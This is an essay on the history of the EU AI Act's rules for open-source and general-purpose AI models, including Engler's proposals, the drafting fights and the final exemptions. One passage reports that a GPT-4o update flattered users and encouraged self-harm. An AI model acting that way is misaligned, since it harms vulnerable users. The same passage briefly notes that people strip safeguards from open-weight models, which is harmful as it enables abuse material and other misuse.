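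Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023) points out that the brief does not consider open source separately, which affects how much of it counts against Engler. Gebru and colleagues complained that developers could profit from distant applications while avoiding responsibility for them. This is a strong argument against exempting Google, but not against exempting students who give a model away. Their point about data applies to both. If a model has memorised somebody's medical records, it makes no difference to that person whether the developer was paid. They also conceded that there was not yet an agreed standard for evaluating such models, so it is unclear what a small developer would have had to do to comply.

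### Making the model move

In autumn 2022, Engler developed an alternative to the Council's articles. The CEPS paper starts from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's argument that responsibility should fall on whoever can most effectively identify and reduce a risk. With general-purpose AI, there may be no such party, because the original developer understands the model but does not know how customers will use it, while the downstream developer knows the use but may not understand the model.

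Engler and Renda therefore wanted the two to share information. They proposed that the Act discourage, but not ban, the use of models through APIs in high-risk products. It could require the original developer to keep working with its customers after a product went on sale, or encourage developers to sell or transfer the model itself with detailed documentation. They also suggested a voluntary code of conduct. They disagreed with one of the paper's funders, the Future of Life Institute, which wanted an outside body to assess every GPAI system before release.

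In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, a November essay for Tech Policy Press, Engler (2022) proposed turning the encouragement into an obligation. A developer that wanted to sell a model for use in hiring, medicine, education or any other high-risk area would have to give the downstream developer the model itself, with documentation of the data and the training process. The downstream developer could then test the model as often as it liked, remove parts of it or retrain it. Most of this is impossible through an API, and thorough testing is expensive because the customer pays by the amount of data. Once it had the model, the downstream developer would carry all the legal duties, and regulators would have only one company to deal with.

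The rule would apply to every pre-trained model in a high-risk use, so the EU would not have to define general-purpose AI. It would also address Bender's point about documentation, at least for commercial products. For open models, the transfer happens when the developer publishes the weights. Engler and Renda thought the company deploying the model should then be solely responsible. They called documentation of an open model very valuable but did not propose requiring it.

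Engler expected companies to resist, since an API lets them charge continuously and protect their intellectual property. Some might have stopped selling to hospitals and employers rather than give up the weights of their best model. The proposal also assumes that a downstream developer can use what it receives. Gebru and colleagues worried that it would lack resources as well as access, and a small medical software company would gain little from a copy of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Engler and Renda had seen part of this problem. They thought that making the deployer solely responsible might not work for a model that needs massive hardware, and that smaller firms might instead rely on outside audits of large open-source systems.

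The EU did not adopt the idea. The final Act divides duties among the companies along the chain, as *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* describes.

### Proliferation harms

Engler also discussed the private individuals Bender had asked about. He used the term "proliferation harms" for harms that come from a model's existence and easy availability rather than from its commercial use. His examples included non-consensual pornography, harassment and disinformation. He admitted that his proposal would not prevent these harms and would probably make them "mildly worse", because it encouraged developers to share models. But he did not think the Council's rules would prevent them either. He argued that "no intervention at the model level" could, and that governments should instead rely on measures such as content moderation by online platforms and laws like the EU's Digital Services Act.

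These harms have since become a much larger part of the debate. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have also altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Rules for companies that sell hiring tools or medical devices do not apply to the people doing this. Some of them can be prosecuted under criminal law, but only if the police can find them.

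A developer also cannot recall published weights. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's closed models, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it has published.

The size of the risk depends on the model. Many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which describes highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that well-resourced groups will account for most misuse of the largest open-weight models, because these models need so much expertise and hardware. This is somewhat reassuring about Kimi K3, but not about smaller models that run on an ordinary computer. Anyone who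 alters a model can also share it with people who could not have altered it themselves.

Engler's claim that no change to the model itself can help was too strong, but it is closer to the truth for the harms he listed than for some others. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. In experiments that Casper and colleagues review, this substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. One version of the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents. Another team found that filtering did not work on gpt-oss. The method appears to work best on whole fields of science. It does not reliably stop people from making a model toxic or getting it to comply with harmful requests, which are much closer to the harms Engler listed. Enough further training can undo any safeguard,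 so developers can only make this slow and expensive.

Some companies already take precautions before they publish weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's data. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing Large 4. It found that the finished model refused 97% of malicious requests related to hacking, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model. These figures describe the models before anyone has tampered with them. Still, the difference suggests that a developer's choices before release affect what an ordinary user can do with a model. Mistral's precautions also did not stop it from releasing Large 4.

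Moonshot and Mistral chose to do this. As CFG points out, the industry has no common standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats developers as the first line of defence and asks them to build safeguards into the model itself.

Engler's point about releases in other countries is still a problem for any European rule, particularly now that many of the strongest open models come from China. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that open-weight models will inevitably spread widely and calls for society to become more resilient to their risks, which is close to what Engler recommended. But it also calls for safer models, and for tests of what a model can do after someone maliciously retrains it.

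CFG wants release standards that depend on a model's risk. Developers of less capable models would face few restrictions, while developers of the most capable would need strong evidence that they can control the dangers. The final Act's systemic-risk rules also target the most capable models. Such rules regulate release, which Engler opposed in 2022, but they could spare most of the non-profit and volunteer projects he was trying to protect.

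## The open-source exemption and the article's influence on it

On 5 September 2022, twelve days after Engler's article appeared, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee adopted an opinion on the AI Act that included an exemption for open-source AI. The vote was 17 to 1, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). The opinion was only advisory, because two other committees were drafting Parliament's position. At the time, neither the Commission nor the Council had treated open-source AI differently from other AI.

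Over the next fifteen months, legislators and lobbyists proposed several other designs for an exemption. They disagreed mainly about what developers of open models should have to do in return, and whether the largest models should be exempt at all.

### Exempt until somebody pays

Article 2(4a) of the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) would exempt open-source AI systems from the Act until someone put them into service or made them available on the market "in return for payment". This included payment for the system itself, hosting or technical support. As in Engler's approach, publishing a model created no duties, and whoever put it into service took on the provider's duties.

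The committee gave an economic reason. Open-source software contributes €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP, and its users bear the liability unless they pay a supplier that accepts it. The committee wanted open-source AI to work the same way.

Its loose definition of open-source AI covered systems, data and trained models "distributed under open licenses" without explaining which licences were open. The committee also copied the Council's definition of general-purpose AI, including the words about open source that Engler had objected to. Later that year, the Mozilla Foundation concluded in its policy brief *Artificial Intelligence Act* that the committee would make open-source developers responsible for all of a provider's duties. Mozilla seems to have overlooked Article 2(4a), which exempted those developers from the Act until the system was sold or put into service.

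GitHub's position paper *EU AI Act* (20 October 2022) found a more serious problem, which was that the committee's wording left it unclear whether the Act would apply to a high-risk system supplied for free. GitHub proposed ending the exemption whenever anyone offered a system, free or paid, for a high-risk use, so that companies could not escape the Act by open-sourcing a dangerous product.

GitHub also wanted the Act to state that a pre-trained model is not an AI system if it cannot produce outputs directly. A file of weights does nothing until somebody adds software to run it, whether a volunteer releases it or a company sells it to a hospital, so the change would have helped some commercial developers as much as volunteers. GitHub also wanted open-source developers to have no duty to help the companies that built on their work.

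### Exempt in return for information

Mozilla proposed that the Act exempt an open-source general-purpose model if its developer did not offer it as a commercial service and gave downstream developers the information they needed to comply. Mozilla gave the example of a company that fine-tunes another firm's model through an API to summarise job applicants' writing samples. The company cannot document the original training data because it has never seen them. If the model were open, much of this information could already be public.

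Open Future supported this approach in an analysis written around the end of 2022, but noted that Mozilla had not specified what information would be enough. The condition partly answers Tarkowski's objection that Engler had not explained which features of open source could substitute for regulation. It also suits volunteers better than Article 4b did, because they could write the documentation once, before release, and would not have to monitor how people used the model afterwards.

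In a draft of 23 September 2022, the Council of the European Union stopped applying the high-risk requirements directly to GPAI and left the Commission to decide later how they should apply. The Commission would do so in an implementing act (a detailed rule made under the main law), after studying the likely effects and technical feasibility. The Council kept this arrangement in the position it adopted on 6 December. It also kept the exceptions for research, for smaller firms and for providers who excluded high-risk uses, but had none for open source as such. Open Future thought that a licence restricting use, like BLOOM's, might satisfy the exception for excluding high-risk uses, but it was unsure how anyone would enforce the restrictions.

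Developers would therefore have had no immediate duties under Article 4b, but they could not have known what duties to expect. Creative Commons warned in *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* that the wait might be a significant barrier to innovation and sharing. Engler had also predicted a chilling effect largely because of uncertainty, so the Council's change only partly met his objection.

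### Parliament leaves out foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT a week before the Council adopted its position. Microsoft's AI-powered Bing, GPT-4 and Google's Bard followed while Parliament was still negotiating. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) attributes much of Parliament's approach to concern about such models. The text that Parliament's lead committees adopted on 11 May 2023 exempted open-source "AI components", which included software, data and models, unless a provider supplied them as part of a system that was high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules. The exemption did not apply to foundation models, which were the models Engler had written about.

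Open-source organisations had tried to prevent this. In April, GitHub, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and five other organisations sent a letter, *AI Act open source exemption*, to Benifei, Voss and two other members of Parliament. They asked for the sentence excluding these models to be deleted, but Parliament kept it. The organisations calculated that EleutherAI's Pythia models would require nearly 2,500 entries in an EU database, which assumes that a regulator would have counted every intermediate version as a separate model.

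The text also contradicted itself. Under one recital, putting open-source components on a public repository did not amount to placing them on the market, but Article 28b imposed duties on providers of foundation models even if the models were free and open source. Open Future could not tell whether someone who only uploaded a foundation model would have to comply. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, so a cautious developer would have had to assume the duties applied.

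Open Future proposed basic requirements for all foundation models, including open ones, and further requirements for those that companies sold or deployed at scale. In their joint paper that summer, EleutherAI and its co-signatories developed a similar scheme. The basic requirements would cover transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. A new AI Office would set the threshold above which the further requirements applied, even to models nobody was selling. The signatories still maintained that uploading a model to a public repository did not place it on the market, so a purely non-commercial release might have escaped even the basic requirements. But they now accepted that some open models should carry legal duties because of their size or reach, whereas Engler had wanted regulation to depend only on how people used a model.

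### What the final law requires

The negotiators settled on a similar division. In December 2023 they were working from a *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, which exempted open-source models from some duties but gave no exemption to the most capable ones. The final Act does this in three provisions:

- Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless somebody places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.
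- Article 53(2) exempts the providers of open-source GPAI models from two of the four main duties on GPAI providers. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.
- Article 54(6) spares open-source providers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative inside it.

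Articles 53(2) and 54(6) do not apply to models with systemic risk.

Article 53(2) exempts open-source providers from the duties to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to downstream developers. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training because, according to the Act's recitals, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or show how the developer respected copyright.

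This partly addresses Emily Bender's argument that only the people who collect training data can document it thoroughly, but it differs considerably from Mozilla's proposal. Mozilla would have exempted open-source developers only if they gave downstream companies what they needed to comply. The Act frees developers from the duty to inform those companies and requires less disclosure instead. A medical software firm that builds on an open model can find out how the model is constructed and broadly what it was trained on, but may not get the test results and data details it needs for its own paperwork.

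The remaining duties are much lighter than those in Article 4b of the 2022 draft. A developer does not have to assess the model's conformity or monitor it after release. EleutherAI already documented its training data in detail, so writing a summary should take it little work. The copyright policy is harder for volunteers, because they have to find and respect any rights that publishers and artists have reserved in the material they collect. Somebody also has to be responsible for that policy, which is difficult to arrange for a project that is not a legal entity.

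### Why the largest models get no exemption

The Act presumes that a GPAI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Protection against theft matters less once the developer has published the weights, but the other duties still make sense for an open model.

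The compromise proposal listed "release and distribution strategies" and the possibility of removing a model's safeguards among the factors that affect systemic risk. The final Act adds that the necessary measures may be harder to take after an open release. The Act therefore comes close to treating the spread of the most capable models as dangerous in itself. Engler had pointed out that the 2022 draft did not do this.

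Some European open-weight models are now large enough to be subject to these duties. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 chips for two months, or roughly 2 × 10^10 chip-seconds. The model would have passed the threshold if each chip averaged 5 × 10^14 operations a second, which is well within what Nvidia's most advanced chips can do. Large 4 is therefore almost certainly above the threshold, so Mistral would have to meet the full set of duties under any licence.

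Volunteer projects are usually far smaller. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). The largest model in EleutherAI's Pythia series has 12 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 2 × 10^22 operations. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that set 10^23 operations as an indicative minimum for a GPAI model, so EleutherAI would probably have no GPAI duties for Pythia even without the open-source exemption in Article 53(2). The 2022 draft had no such minimum. The minimum may help the smallest projects Engler wanted to protect more than the exemption does.

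### Who can call a model open source

While Parliament and the Council were negotiating, Muller and Rebrean argued in *AIA Trilogue Topics*, written for the Dutch organisation ALLAI, that open-source AI had no clear definition. They warned that an exemption would lead to false claims of open-source status. They also doubted that it would help the market as much as its supporters hoped, since a company might struggle to build a compliant high-risk product from components that had met none of the Act's requirements. They wanted a strict definition, a separate decision on whether to waive each duty, and a way for regulators to intervene if an exempt component became too risky.

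The final Act does part of this. It keeps two duties, withdraws the exemption from models with systemic risk, and lists the freedoms a licence must grant. Its recitals also exclude from the exemption components that developers monetise, for example by charging for technical support, though putting a component on an open repository does not count as monetising it.

Whether Meta's Llama models qualified for the exemption depended on how "open source" was defined. Meta called Llama open source, but its licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, rejected Meta's description and did so again in February 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, published that July, a model does not qualify if its licence sets limits based on a company's number of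 users or allows only research or non-commercial use. Llama therefore does not qualify. Kimi K3 probably does not either, since large business users must buy a commercial licence.

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which works out to roughly 4 × 10^23 operations. That is enough to make it a GPAI model but far below the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights, so a similar model released today might qualify for the exemption if a regulator found every restriction in its licence proportionate. Otherwise, the restrictions meant to prevent misuse would mean that its developers also had to write the technical documentation and inform downstream companies.

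These distinctions have had financial consequences since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine GPAI providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, did not change the three open-source provisions. Its main aim was to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, by up to sixteen months for uses such as hiring. The delay matters for Engler's argument because he relied on those rules to catch dangerous uses of open models. Until they apply, a company can build a hiring tool on an exempt model, and neither the company nor the model's developer has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

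### How much of this goes back to Engler

The best evidence for Engler's influence is Open Future's statement that the discussion of open source and the Act "can be traced back" to his post, which other outlets and organisations then picked up. Open Future took part in that discussion and was writing only a few months later. GitHub's October 2022 paper also links to his article, in its request that legislators recognise the special role of open-source software. The April 2023 letter and the joint paper link to it in their opening pages on the value of openness, well away from their requests for legal wording.

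GitHub and Open Future signed both the letter and the joint paper, so these sources are not independent. They show that Engler's article reached a well-organised group of lobbyists and gave them an argument to cite, but they don't show whether it reached the people drafting the law.

The legal affairs committee voted soon after the article appeared. Parliament is in recess for most of August, and committees usually negotiate their compromises before the vote, so Engler would have had very little time to affect the wording. The amendments that committee members tabled in March, published as the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), do not propose an open-source exemption to the articles on the Act's scope and definitions. The exemption may have come from Voss's earlier draft or from negotiations over the following months, but its exact origin is unclear.

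The March amendments, proposed five months before Engler's article, already contained two of the ideas behind the exemption. Svenja Hahn and two other liberal committee members described general-purpose AI as "often open source software". They also proposed that anyone who adapted such a system for a regulated purpose should become its provider, while the original developer would only have to supply information.

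Some of the later wording can be traced more clearly to the Commission's proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act. Parliament's draft of March 2023 listed the signs that someone was supplying an open-source component commercially: charging for it or for technical support, using a software platform to make money from other services, or using personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. This list is almost word for word the one in the Commission's proposal, which GitHub had quoted as a model in October 2022. A shortened version remains in the final AI Act's recitals. The Commission published the cybersecurity proposal three weeks after Engler's article, but such proposals take months to prepare, so the idea of exempting non-commercial open source was circulating in Brussels before his article appeared.

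There is even less sign of Engler's influence in the Council. Its September draft relaxed the duties on general-purpose AI, and the presidency had drawn on comments from governments that were due nine days after his article came out. But the presidency attributed the change to the particular characteristics of general-purpose systems, technical feasibility and market developments. The change also applied to closed models, and the definition still mentioned open-source software, so any government that raised Engler's objection had not persuaded the others to remove the mention.

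When the negotiators settled the final text, they were also dealing with ChatGPT, a year of lobbying by open-source organisations, and opposition from France, Germany and Italy to binding rules for foundation models. Article 2(12) is close to what Engler had asked for, since it exempts most open-source systems until somebody uses them for something the Act regulates. The rules for models depart from his position because they impose duties when a developer releases a model, and the heaviest duties apply to both open and closed models.
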